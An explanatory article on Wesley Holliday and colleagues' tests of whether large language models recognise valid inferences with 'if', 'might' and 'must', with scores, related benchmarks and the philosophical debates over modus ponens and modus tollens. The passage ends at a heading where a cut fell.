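# Wesley Holliday's research on logical reasoning in large language models

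## The question, the logic behind it and how the test was run

Wesley Holliday is a logician and professor of philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. Holliday's research on large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, tests whether they can tell correct logical inferences from fallacies. In the main study, *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models from 2023 and 2024 short yes-or-no questions, most of them about sentences with "if", "might" or "must". Every model made some basic mistakes, and even the best gave answers that contradicted one another.

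Mandelkern, one of Holliday's two co-authors, is an associate professor of philosophy at New York University who works on the philosophy of language. He and Holliday had already written together on the logic of "might" and "must". Zhang, the other co-author, studied cognitive science, computer science, logic and philosophy at Berkeley and is now a doctoral student in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

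Holliday and his coauthors chose "if", "might" and "must" because people use these words to reason about situations other than the one in front of them. Someone making a plan compares what would happen under different actions, and someone looking for a cause asks whether the effect would have occurred without it. Philosophers, linguists and logicians have studied such reasoning closely for half a century. They largely agree on whether many of the inferences are valid, but still argue about some. The researchers wanted to know how far language models had mastered the same inferences.

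Holliday and colleagues first posted the paper on 30 January 2024. A revision of 4 July covered 25 models. The final version, dated 13 October, added more models and inferences, and they presented it in November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. OpenAI's o1 models came out too late for the paper, so the researchers put the o1 results in their online data. These were early reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long reasoning process before they answer.

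### What counts as a logical inference

Holliday and colleagues use "logical reasoning" in a strict sense, which they trace to the logician Alfred Tarski. An inference is logically valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever the non-logical words mean. The logical words include "and", "or", "not", "if", "must" and "might". Other researchers who test language models often use "logical reasoning" for reasoning of any kind, including inferences that rest on background knowledge.

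Their example is the step from "A is to the left of B" to "B is to the right of A". Nobody would dispute it, but it is not logically valid, because it depends on the meanings of "left" and "right". If "taller than" replaces "to the left of" and the conclusion stays the same, the step fails, since A can be taller than B without B being to the right of A. The step from "A is to the left of B" to "something is to the left of B" is logically valid. It relies only on the word "something", so it still holds when "taller than" or any other relation replaces "to the left of" in both sentences.

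Logical validity depends on an inference's shape, which logicians call an inference pattern and write with letters in place of sentences. For example, modus tollens is the pattern "if p, then q; not q; therefore not p". It is valid, and anyone who has mastered it should accept it whether the sentences are about weddings, planets or invented words.

The test takes its format from earlier work on natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers in that field usually judge entailment by common sense, but Holliday and colleagues used the logician's standard of validity.

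Holliday and his coauthors also kept each inference to one step, which makes it easier to see which patterns a model accepts. Most earlier benchmarks of strictly logical reasoning require a proof with several steps, and a wrong answer at the end does not show which step failed. The researchers regard single steps as more fundamental, and suggest that a model's inability to recognize them could help explain its failures on longer problems. But a model could get every single step right and still fail at a long proof, so a high score on this test would not by itself establish skill at mathematics.

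### "Might" and "must"

To say which patterns are valid, we need an account of what the logical words mean. The standard account of "might" and "must" uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "It must be raining" is true if it is raining in every world that fits what the speaker knows, and "it might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one of those worlds. So "must" works like "every" and "might" works like "some", but applied to worlds instead of people or objects. Logicians write □p for "must p" and ◇p for "might p", and they call words with this kind of meaning epistemic modals because they concern knowledge.

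Suppose Ann knows only that her keys are in the kitchen or the hall. In some of the worlds that fit her knowledge, the keys are in the kitchen, and in others they are in the hall. It is therefore true that the keys must be in one of the two rooms and that they might be in the kitchen. It is false that they must be in the kitchen, because they might be in the hall.

By these definitions, "The keys might not be in the kitchen" is true if the keys are elsewhere in some open world. "It's not the case that the keys must be in the kitchen" is true under the same condition. In symbols, ◇¬p and ¬□p are equivalent, where ¬ stands for "not". Logicians call this relation duality. It matters for the experiment because a model that accepts duality has to treat the two sentences alike wherever they appear as premises.

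The study is about the epistemic use of these words, but they have other uses. In "You must eat this cookie", for example, the relevant worlds are those in which everyone meets their obligations, regardless of what anyone knows.

Even there the standard account has trouble, as Mandelkern explains in *Modals and conditionals*. On that account, "it might be raining" means roughly "for all we know, it's raining". Yet one can coherently suppose that for all we know it's raining and that in fact it isn't, whereas "Suppose it might be raining but it isn't" sounds incoherent. Treating "might p, and not p" as a contradiction causes a different problem in classical logic, where if two sentences contradict each other, the first entails the negation of the second. "Might p" would then entail p, so anything that might be true would be true. Theorists have proposed several solutions, some of which change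 the logic of "and". This is one reason to expect that patterns with modals will not always behave like the textbook patterns they resemble.

### Two readings of "if"

Introductory logic courses treat "if p, then q" as the material conditional, which is false when p is true and q is false, and true in every other case. This definition is appealing because the truth of the whole depends only on whether p and q are actually true, so there is no need to consider other possible situations. Nearly all specialists nonetheless reject it as an account of what "if" means in English.

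Their main alternative uses possible worlds. On this view, "if p, then q" is true when q holds in all the relevant worlds where p holds. Suppose Ann never drops a glass. Read as a material conditional, "If Ann drops the glass, it will bounce" is automatically true, because its first part is false. On the possible-worlds reading, the sentence is false if the glass shatters in any of the relevant worlds where she does drop it.

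Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, the philosophers who developed the approach, took the relevant worlds to be those closest to the actual one. They disagreed over whether there is always a single closest world. Suppose nobody flips a fair coin. For Stalnaker, either "if Ann flips it, it will land heads" or "if Ann flips it, it will not land heads" is still true, because the coin either lands heads or doesn't in the single closest world where Ann flips it. Lewis allowed worlds to tie for closest, and if the coin lands heads in one of the tied worlds and tails in another, both conditionals are false.

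Linguists mostly follow Angelika Kratzer, who holds that an if-clause narrows the set of worlds that a modal ranges over, and that "if" is not itself an operator. "The picnic must be off if it's raining" is an ordinary "must" sentence restricted to rainy worlds. Where a conditional contains no visible modal, Kratzer assumes a silent one. Mandelkern notes that the theory's predictions closely match Lewis's for conditionals built from sentences that contain no modals or conditionals. The two theories differ when one conditional sits inside another, even over modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and p to q.

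### Writing the questions

Holliday and colleagues built a bank of questions covering dozens of inference patterns. For each pattern, they wrote one model example by hand. The example for modus tollens has the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was not at the wedding". The question is whether one can infer that Mary was not there.

They then produced 19 more examples of each pattern with the help of AI tools, mostly Anthropic's Claude 2, and checked and corrected them by hand. One is about an alien who visited Mars and a robot who visited Jupiter. The pattern fixes the logic of every question in advance, so the AI tools supplied little more than nouns and verbs. This reduces the risk of circularity in using one language model to help write a test for others, including later Claude models.

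When a question uses ordinary words, a model might answer from facts about the world rather than from logic. For example, it might say "yes" when asked whether it follows that the alien did not visit Mars, simply because no alien is known to have done so. To guard against this, Holliday and his coauthors wrote 20 further versions of each pattern with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled".

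For patterns with two premises, they also swapped the order of the premises in both the ordinary and the nonsense versions, so a pattern like modus tollens came in four forms. Premise order does not affect validity in classical logic, so a model that changes its answer after a swap is responding to something other than the argument's classical form.

### Prompts, settings and repeated questions

The authors put each question to the models in three ways. In the zero-shot condition, they gave the model no worked examples and told it to "Answer only with 'yes' or 'no' and nothing else," so it could not write out any reasoning before answering.

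In the few-shot condition, four solved examples came before the question. They used only "and" and "or", with no conditionals or modals, so they could show a model what kind of inference the authors had in mind without giving away any of the patterns under test. One shows that "Ann went to the store" does not imply that Ann went to the store and Bob went to the beach. The correct answer was "yes" in two examples and "no" in the other two.

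In the chain-of-thought condition, models were told to reason step by step, explain their reasoning, and only then answer "yes" or "no". Some of the smallest models, such as Llama 2 7B, needed extra reminders to reason before answering. Otherwise all models received the same prompts.

The researchers ran each condition at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the word it rates most probable, so one answer per question is enough. With 20 questions, a model's score on one version of a pattern therefore moves in steps of five percentage points. At temperature 1 the model draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get "yes" one time and "no" the next. At this setting the researchers asked each question repeatedly and recorded how often each answer came up.

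To save money, they moved on to the next question if a model's first ten answers were the same (five for the more expensive models). Otherwise they asked the question 20 times in all. This rule pushes the recorded frequencies toward the extremes. A model that says "yes" nine times out of ten has about a 35% chance of starting with ten straight "yes" answers and a 59% chance of starting with five. It would then be recorded as always saying "yes". The distortion seems to be small. For OpenAI's models, they could compare their counts with the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers, and the counts and probabilities agreed closely. The problem does not affect the paper's headline ranking, which uses temperature 0.

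The experiments cost about $3,000 in total in model access fees. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang have published the code, the questions and the models' responses in *llm-logic*, so anyone can rerun the test on a newer system.

To check whether 20 examples of a pattern were enough, Holliday and his co-authors compared how often models said "yes" to the ordinary version of a pattern with how often they said "yes" to the nonsense version. Across the main patterns the correlation was .85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were responding mainly to logical form and not to the details of particular examples. That is a fair reading, but squaring .85 gives about .72, so more than a quarter of the variation in one set of answers does not line up with the other. Also, a model with an answer bias, meaning a tendency to say "yes" (or "no") whatever the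 logic of the question, would answer both versions alike without any grasp of form. The researchers also tried other wordings of the question, such as "deduce" for "infer", with little effect.

### Deciding which answers are right

The paper's main results concern 20 patterns, which the authors sorted by how far experts agree about them. Eleven are uncontroversial, and only these count toward the overall scores. Five of the eleven are valid, including modus ponens and modus tollens, and six are invalid, including the step from "if p, then q" to "if q, then p". This near-even split gives some protection against answer bias. If each pattern has equal weight, a model that always says "yes" gets five out of eleven, slightly worse than a coin toss.

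The other nine are controversial. Three concern the meaning of "if". For example, whether "if p, then q" guarantees "if p and r, then q" depends on whether one adopts the material conditional or a possible-worlds account. The remaining six involve "might" or "must", sometimes combined with "if" or "or". Experts mostly agree about whether ordinary people are inclined to draw these inferences, but they disagree about why. Some hold that the pattern really is valid (or invalid), while others think that the meaning of the words shifts between premise and conclusion. For these nine, Holliday and his coauthors reported how often models answered "yes" and compared that with the human tendencies described in the literature, without marking answers right or wrong in the overall score.

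For both groups, the standard was the published judgment of experts in philosophy, logic and linguistics. Holliday and his coauthors tested no human subjects and left a direct comparison between people and models for later work.

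## Simple inferences with agreed answers

The table gives an everyday example of each of the eleven patterns that experts agree about.

| Pattern | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | | |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p or q; ¬q; so p | The keys are upstairs or downstairs. They aren't downstairs. So they're upstairs. |
| Modus ponens | p → q; p; so q | If it's Sunday, the shop is closed. It's Sunday. So the shop is closed. |
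| Modus tollens | p → q; ¬q; so ¬p | If it's Sunday, the shop is closed. The shop isn't closed. So it isn't Sunday. |
| "Might not" to "not must" | ◇¬p; so ¬□p | Ann might not be home. So it's not the case that Ann must be home. |
| "Not must" to "might not" | ¬□p; so ◇¬p | It's not the case that Ann must be home. So Ann might not be home. |
| **Invalid** | | |
| Affirming the consequent | p → q; q; so p | If it's Sunday, the shop is closed. The shop is closed. So it's Sunday. |
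| Denying the antecedent | p → q; ¬p; so ¬q | If it's Sunday, the shop is closed. It isn't Sunday. So the shop isn't closed. |
| Conversion | p → q; so q → p | If it's Sunday, the shop is closed. So if the shop is closed, it's Sunday. |
| Inversion | p → q; so ¬p → ¬q | If it's Sunday, the shop is closed. So if it isn't Sunday, the shop isn't closed. |
| Splitting "must" across "or" | □(p or q); so □p or □q | The keys must be upstairs or downstairs. So they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs. |
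| Merging two "mights" | ◇p and ◇q; so ◇(p and q) | The keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs. So they might be both upstairs and downstairs. |

One example shows that the four patterns with "if" are invalid. Suppose a shop closes on Sundays and public holidays, and today is a holiday Monday. It is true that if it's Sunday, the shop is closed. Affirming the consequent concludes that it's Sunday because the shop is closed, and denying the antecedent concludes that the shop is open because it isn't Sunday. Both conclusions are false. Conversion and inversion make the same mistakes, but their conclusions are conditionals, "if the shop is closed, it's Sunday" and "if it isn't Sunday, the shop is open".

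### Scores with and without reasoning steps

None of the 29 models that Holliday and colleagues tested in 2024 reached 90% on these patterns in the zero-shot condition, where models had to answer immediately. Guessing would give about 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), came first with 89.5%. Smaller models in the same family scored much lower, with 81.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 53.7%, barely better than guessing, for the 8-billion version.

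| Model | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.7% | 88.7% | 9.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0% | 89.8% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% | 21.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of every model. The strongest models had little room to improve, so the gap between them and the others narrowed. Reasoning steps reduced Claude 3 Opus's gap behind Llama 3.1 405B from 15.5 points to less than one. A zero-shot score can therefore greatly understate what a model is able to work out.

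Solved examples in the prompt helped much less. Some models did better with them and others did worse, and Holliday and colleagues found no significant difference overall. They concluded that the models already understood the question but could not consistently recognize valid patterns.

These examples did not demonstrate the tested patterns, and examples that do can have a large effect. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five models one solved example of every pattern in their test. GPT-4o's score on one-premise inferences about obligation and permission rose from 84% to 97%. The researchers point out that a model could improve this way by matching the surface form of the examples, without reasoning any better.

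Ozeki and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of four of the five models on one-premise inferences about what is certain or possible. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 76% to 67%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 92% to 96%. The researchers often saw a model make a mistake in an intermediate step and carry it through to the answer.

### Two fallacies with "must" and "might"

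Almost all the models in the 2024 study, including the best ones, accepted the last two patterns in the table. Holliday and colleagues use an example about lost keys to show why both are invalid. Suppose the keys must be upstairs or downstairs, and nobody knows which. They are upstairs in only some of the open possibilities, so it is false that they must be upstairs. For the same reason, it is false that they must be downstairs.

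The same example shows that the other pattern is invalid. The keys might be upstairs, because they are upstairs in one open possibility, and they might be downstairs, because they are downstairs in another. But they are not in both places in any one possibility, so it is false that they might be both upstairs and downstairs.

The models made mistakes when "might" or "must" was combined with "or" or "and". The words themselves were not the problem, since the models generally handled the two valid inferences between "might not" and "not must".

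The test's own example of merging two "mights" is less clear-cut than the keys. An envelope might be upstairs and might be under a bed, and the question is whether it might be upstairs under a bed. The conclusion is quite likely to be true, since an envelope can be in both places, but it does not follow, because the only bed might be downstairs. A model that judged whether the conclusion was plausible, rather than whether the premise guaranteed it, would answer "yes".

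These two fallacies have only a small effect on the overall score, though the researchers do not calculate how small. The score averages about thirty variants of the eleven patterns, including versions with invented words or swapped premises. The two modal fallacies have one premise each, so they supply only four of these variants. A model that failed all four and got everything else right would score about 26 out of 30, or 87%. If all eleven patterns counted equally, the same model would score 82%.

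A model can therefore score in the high eighties while getting every question on two basic patterns wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, at 89.5%, must have answered some of these questions correctly. With chain-of-thought prompting, thirteen models scored between 86% and 92%, close to what a model would score if it got all of these questions wrong and the rest right. But the paper does not chart the two patterns separately for that condition, so other errors may be responsible.

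### Links to other benchmarks

Holliday and colleagues compared the models' zero-shot scores with three popular measures of general ability. Chatbot Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The correlations were .81 with Chatbot Arena, .85 with MMLU and .75 with GSM8K.

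The researchers take this to support the view that logical reasoning is related to mathematical and general ability and helps predict both. They leave open whether improving a model's logic would improve its reasoning elsewhere. Another, simpler explanation is that larger and better models do well on most tests. If a shared reasoning skill explained the link, one might expect the mathematics test to have the highest correlation, but it has the lowest. However, the comparison covers only about two dozen models, too few for the difference between .75 and .85 to mean much.

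### Do models simply favor "yes"?

In both modal fallacies, a model answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", so the models may be biased toward answering "yes", and logic may have little effect on their answers.

A model that always said "yes" would score only about 50%, so bias alone cannot explain the best scores. Even if a model accepted every valid inference, it would have to reject nearly 80% of the invalid ones to score 89.5%. A score near 50%, such as Mistral 7B's, is much less informative, because the model might always say "yes", always say "no" or answer at random.

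In questions on affirming the consequent, replacing "infer" with any of five substitutes changed models' answers little, with correlations above .9. Holliday and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked whether the form of argument was "logically valid". Some models then accepted fewer fallacies, perhaps because their training data included texts on formal logic, but some also accepted fewer valid inferences. The new wording therefore seems to have made models more reluctant to say "yes" rather than better at telling valid inferences from fallacies.

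### A larger test with "probably"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) designed a test to separate bias from competence. It has 14,320 questions about "probably", "might", "must" and similar expressions. They gave it to 29 models, mostly newer than those in the 2024 study, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemma 4 family.

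Ten of their thirteen patterns are valid, such as the step from "probably" to "might". One of the three invalid patterns is the step from "probably p" and "probably q" to "probably both". If two unrelated events each have a 60% chance, the chance that both happen is only 36%. The step from "might p" and "might q" to "might both" fails for a similar reason.

The researchers asked each question in an affirmative form, such as "Is it true that…?", and a negated form, such as "Is it false that…?". In their answer key, negation turns a "yes" into a "no" and the reverse. They then calculated two accuracies for each model, one for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one for questions whose correct answer is "no", giving valid and invalid patterns equal weight in each. The lower of the two is the model's "competence floor":

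floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5, and a perfect reasoner has a floor of 1. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right on about 94% of the questions where the answer was "yes" but on fewer than 10% of those where it was "no", so its floor was 0.095. Its overall accuracy was 55%, which alone would not have distinguished it from a model that guesses at random.

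Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B did best with 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.570. Hasan and colleagues conclude that state-of-the-art models fail to reason reliably about such sentences, and that most have a fixed preference for one answer.

This conclusion goes too far for the stronger models. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, and used the lowest reasoning setting for models that always reason. The scores therefore measure immediate answers, which the 2024 results show can be much worse than answers reached step by step.

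A second problem is that some of the negated questions are ambiguous. "Does it not follow that…?" can sound like an invitation to agree, so a "yes" may mean that it does follow. Accuracy on this wording was 29%, compared with 49% to 58% on the other four negated wordings. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", and accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. They recognize the ambiguity but still include "Does it not follow that…?" in the floor.

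The answer key is also questionable for some of the other negated questions. For example, the premise that Savir might be at the party does not imply that he will probably be there, so the key's answer to "Is it false that it is probable…?" is "yes". But the premise leaves open whether it is probable, so it does not support that answer. "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" avoids this problem because it is about the inference itself. On that wording and its affirmative counterpart together, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% after rounding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% and Opus 4.7 scored 84%.

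Counting only the affirmative questions raises Opus 4.7's floor from 0.570 to 0.870. It accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, so answer bias explains little of its behavior. Even by this measure, only 10 of the 29 models score above 0.5. The other 19 all have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many of them do have a severe answer bias.

Even a strong model's answers could depend on the subject matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the step to "probably both" 96% of the time when the premises described two people at the same party, but only 56% of the time when they described one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Someone who gives a presentation at an event will normally attend it, so the conclusion is likely to be true, and a model might accept the inference for that reason, as with the envelope.

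### Obligation and certainty

The "must" of obligation shares much of its logic with the "must" of certainty. Cognitive scientists commonly assume that people reason better about obligations. Ozeki and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models by writing inferences of the same form about obligation and certainty.

On questions with one premise and no worked examples, all five models did better on certainty than on obligation. GPT-4o scored 94% on certainty and 84% on obligation. Most of this gap comes from three additional patterns with "or" in the obligation questions, whose status is disputed. On the eight patterns that both sets share, GPT-4o averaged 94% for certainty and 91% for obligation.

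Of the inference patterns tested for both certainty and obligation, the step from "must" to "may" showed the biggest difference. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the inferences from certainty to possibility, but only 57% of those from obligation to permission. The rejections were often due to the wording. For example, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". In the answer key, "can choose to" expresses permission, but the phrase also suggests that one is free not to do it, and on that reading GPT-4o was right.

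On inferences with two premises, the result reversed, and GPT-4o scored 78% on obligation and 63% on certainty. But the answer key for the certainty questions counts a version of modus tollens with "certain" as valid. Holliday and colleagues class the corresponding pattern with "must" as controversial, so some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes may be defensible.

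## Inferences where adding "must", "might" or a second "if" matters

Suppose a dog called Fido is either inside or in the garden, and nobody knows which. Consider this argument:

- Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden.
- It's not the case that he must be in the garden.
- So Fido is inside.

The sentence with "or" sounds true, because the garden is the only place left if Fido isn't inside. It also isn't true that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. But it doesn't follow that he is inside, because he could be in the garden.

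The argument has the form of disjunctive syllogism, "p or q; not q; so p", which is uncontroversial for sentences without modals or conditionals. "Fido is not in the garden" would rule out the garden, but "It's not the case that he must be in the garden" only denies that he is certainly there.

Experts disagree about what has gone wrong. On the standard possible-worlds account, the pattern is valid with "must" as well, and the problem is the sentence with "or". Suppose Fido is in the garden and nobody knows it. "Fido is inside" is false, and "He must be in the garden" is also false because, for all anyone knows, he is inside. The "or" sentence is therefore false, and nobody in this situation is entitled to assert it. This account keeps the pattern valid, but its defenders still have to explain why the "or" sentence sounds so obviously true.

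### Modus tollens and the marbles

Modus tollens, "if p, then q; not q; so not p", runs into similar trouble. Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, imagined an urn with 100 marbles:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 10 | 30 |
| Small | 50 | 10 |

Someone draws a marble at random from 100 and hides it under a cup. If the marble is big, it is likely red, because 30 of the 40 big marbles are red. But the marble is not likely red, because only 40 of the 100 marbles are red. Modus tollens seems to imply that the marble is not big, yet there is a 40% chance that it is big.

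Stojnić (2016) argued in *One's Modus Ponens* that this is not really a case of modus tollens. Suppose someone says that if Jane is out, she is having fun, then points at Mary and says "She is not having fun." It does not follow that Jane is at home, but this is not a counterexample to modus tollens, because "she" refers first to Jane and then to Mary. Stojnić held that "likely" shifts in the same way, meaning likely among the big marbles in the conditional and likely among all the marbles in the other premise.

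Yalcin, who had already considered a reply of this kind, agrees that "likely" takes more information into account in the conditional, but sees no reason to think its meaning has changed. An if-clause may only change the information we use to evaluate the word. Stojnić answers that modals refer back to earlier material by regular rules, as pronouns do. In "A wolf might walk in. It would eat you first", for example, "would" refers to the situation in which the wolf has walked in.

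Both sides agree that one should not conclude that the marble isn't big, so a model that draws this conclusion is wrong on either view. They disagree only about whether the reason is that modus tollens fails or that the interpretation shifts.

Holliday and colleagues used "must" in place of "likely". Their example has the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been there" and "It's not the case that Sue must have been there", and the conclusion that Mary was not there. Someone could accept both premises without accepting the conclusion if Mary's presence would guarantee Sue's but nobody knows whether either of them went.

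### Why some logicians give up classical laws

Holliday and Mandelkern (2022), in *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals*, concluded that disjunctive syllogism really does fail when sentences contain "might" or "must". They take sentences like "Fido isn't inside, but he might be" to be real contradictions. Disjunctive syllogism then leads to the absurd result that anything that might be true is true:

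1. "Fido isn't inside, but he might be" is a contradiction (¬p and ◇p).
2. Its negation is therefore a logical truth.
3. That negation is equivalent to "Either Fido is inside or he must not be inside" (p or □¬p), by the usual rules for "not", "and" and "or" and the duality of "might" and "must".
4. Now suppose that Fido might be inside. By duality, it's not the case that he must not be inside (¬□¬p).
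5. By disjunctive syllogism, Fido is inside.

Holliday and Mandelkern avoid this result by rejecting step 5. A theorist who wants to keep disjunctive syllogism can reject step 1 instead, but then needs another explanation of why such sentences sound contradictory.

They also give up distributivity, the law that lets us infer "either A and B, or A and C" from "A, and either B or C". The sentence "Sue might be the winner and might not be, and either she is the winner or she isn't" just expresses ignorance about whether Sue is the winner. But distributivity would turn it into "either Sue is the winner and might not be, or she isn't the winner and might be", which sounds incoherent.

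Their system keeps most of the other classical laws, including the law that every sentence of the form "p or not p" is true. Some earlier theories that treat these sentences as contradictions lose that law too, although Holliday and Mandelkern know of no evidence from modals against it. In their system, classical logic remains fully reliable for sentences with the same number of layers of modals. It can fail when an argument mixes levels, as the Fido argument does by combining "Fido is inside", which has no modal, with "he must be in the garden", which has one. Holliday and Mandelkern do not claim that theirs is the smallest possible change to classical logic.

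### Three answers that cannot all be right

Although these controversial patterns did not count toward the models' scores, Holliday and colleagues could still check whether a model's answers were compatible with one another. To do this, they also tested a version of each argument with "might not" in place of "not must". Many models in the 2024 study gave these answers about disjunctive syllogism:

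| Inference | Form | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Not must" version | p or □q; ¬□q; so p | Yes |
| "Might not" to "not must" | ◇¬q; so ¬□q | Yes |
| "Might not" version | p or □q; ◇¬q; so p | No |

A short proof shows that these answers contradict one another:

1. Assume p or □q.
2. Assume ◇¬q.
3. From line 2, ¬□q follows, because "might not" implies "not must".
4. From lines 1 and 3, p follows by the "not must" version.

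Lines 1 and 2 are the premises of the "might not" version, and line 4 is its conclusion. Anyone who answers "yes" to the first two questions in the table must therefore answer "yes" to the third. The proof relies only on inferences that the model has accepted, so it works whichever theory of modals is true. A defender of the standard account can answer "yes" to all three questions, and Holliday and Mandelkern would reject both versions of disjunctive syllogism, but no theory supports all three of the models' answers.

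The same proof works for modus tollens. If "p → □q; ¬□q; so ¬p" is valid and "might not" implies "not must", then "p → □q; ◇¬q; so ¬p" is also valid. Some models accepted the "not must" version and rejected the "might not" version. OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave inconsistent answers about disjunctive syllogism, both zero-shot and with chain-of-thought prompting.

The models' answers might have been inconsistent because the researchers had asked the questions in separate conversations, where a model had no access to its earlier answers. The researchers therefore tested six leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, by asking all three questions about disjunctive syllogism in a single conversation, in each of the six possible orders. The answers were still inconsistent much of the time, and how often depended strongly on the order of the questions.

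Carelessness alone would not produce this result. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, and only "yes, yes, no" conflicts with the proof. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would give that combination one time in eight. Consistency is easy to achieve, though, since a model that answered "yes" to every question would also be consistent.

Even if a model read "Fido must be in the garden" as a rule about where the dog is supposed to be, the contradiction would remain, because the proof works for any meaning of "must" that stays the same throughout. A model could avoid the contradiction only by changing its reading from one question to the next, which would be a different kind of unreliability. Holliday and colleagues also wrote the examples to suggest certainty, and "Sue must have been there" is hard to read as an obligation.

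### A second "if"

McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argued that even modus ponens ("if p, then q; p; so q") fails when q is itself a conditional. In one of McGee's examples, an observer sees an animal in a fisherman's net that looks like a large fish. If the animal is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish, because that is what "lungfish" means. The observer believes that it is a fish, but should not conclude that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish, since lungfish are rare and an animal with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise.

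Holliday and colleagues tested the models on a similar case about a basketball championship that only the Lakers, the Warriors or the Celtics can win:

- If the Warriors don't win, then the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't.
- The Warriors won't win.
- So the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't.

Their question described the odds only in words, but numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose the Lakers have a 60% chance, the Warriors 30% and the Celtics 10%. The nested conditional is certain, because there are only three contenders. "The Warriors won't win" is 70% likely. But if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics' chance is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

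The conclusion of a valid argument cannot be less probable than its premises taken together. Here one premise is certain and the other is 70% likely, so if the argument were valid, the conclusion would be at least 70% likely. The gap is much larger with chances of 69%, 30% and 1%, where "The Warriors won't win" is still 70% likely but the conclusion is only about 3% likely. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) explains that the premises of modus ponens constrain the probability of its conclusion much more tightly when the conditional is not nested.

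The nested premise itself is hard to give up. It seems to follow from "if the Warriors and the Lakers both don't win, the Celtics will" by a rule called exportation, which turns "if A and B, then C" into "if A, then if B, then C". McGee proved that exportation and unrestricted modus ponens, with a few modest assumptions, reduce "if" to the material conditional. The central step is short. Let M be "either not A, or B", which is the material reading of "if A, then B":

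1. M and A together entail B, so "if M and A, then B" is true.
2. By exportation, "if M, then if A, then B" is true.
3. If M is true, modus ponens gives "if A, then B".

The English conditional would then be true whenever the material conditional is. Modus ponens guarantees the reverse, so the two would be equivalent. Anyone who denies that they are equivalent therefore has to restrict either modus ponens or exportation.

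Stalnaker's theory keeps modus ponens and gives up exportation, but McGee objects that it gets some sentences wrong. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, won the 1980 US presidential election. The Democrat Jimmy Carter came second and John Anderson, whom McGee counts as another Republican, came a distant third. In the closest world where Reagan loses, Carter wins. From there, the closest world where a Republican wins is one where Reagan wins. The theory therefore implies that if Reagan hadn't won, then if a Republican had won, it would have been Reagan. McGee thinks the natural answer is Anderson.

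### A defence of modus ponens

Many philosophers reply that modus ponens is a rule for reasoning from what we fully accept, and that McGee's premises are only probable. Justin Bledin defended a version of this view in *Modus Ponens Defended* (2015). Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) explain that, on this view, an argument is good if any body of information that includes the premises also includes the conclusion.

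The basketball argument passes this test. Someone who fully accepts that the Warriors won't win has only the Lakers and the Celtics left to consider, and so is certain that the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't. The problem arises only for someone who thinks the Warriors will probably lose but might still win.

This is a good defence of how people use modus ponens in proofs, where they take the premises as given. Mandelkern (2020) argues in *A counterexample to modus ponenses* that the defence does not cover conditionals of the form "if it had been the case that p, it would have been the case that q", because modus ponens can fail for these even when we fully accept the premises.

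The defence does not justify the language models' answers, because Holliday and colleagues asked about probability. After setting out the odds, they asked whether it follows that the Celtics are likely to win if the Lakers don't. Bledin can agree that the answer is "no". The material reading would support a "yes", since it makes the conditional equivalent to "either the Lakers win or the Celtics do", which is 70% likely in the example with numbers. But the models mostly rejected other inferences that only the material reading makes valid, so it would be odd for them to rely on it here.

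The models that did best on the other inferences all answered "yes" to the basketball question in the zero-shot condition. Chain-of-thought prompting helped substantially, but most of the best models still accepted the inference surprisingly often. Accepting it is perhaps the clearest mistake among the controversial patterns, because a simple calculation with the odds shows that "yes" is wrong.

### Free choice

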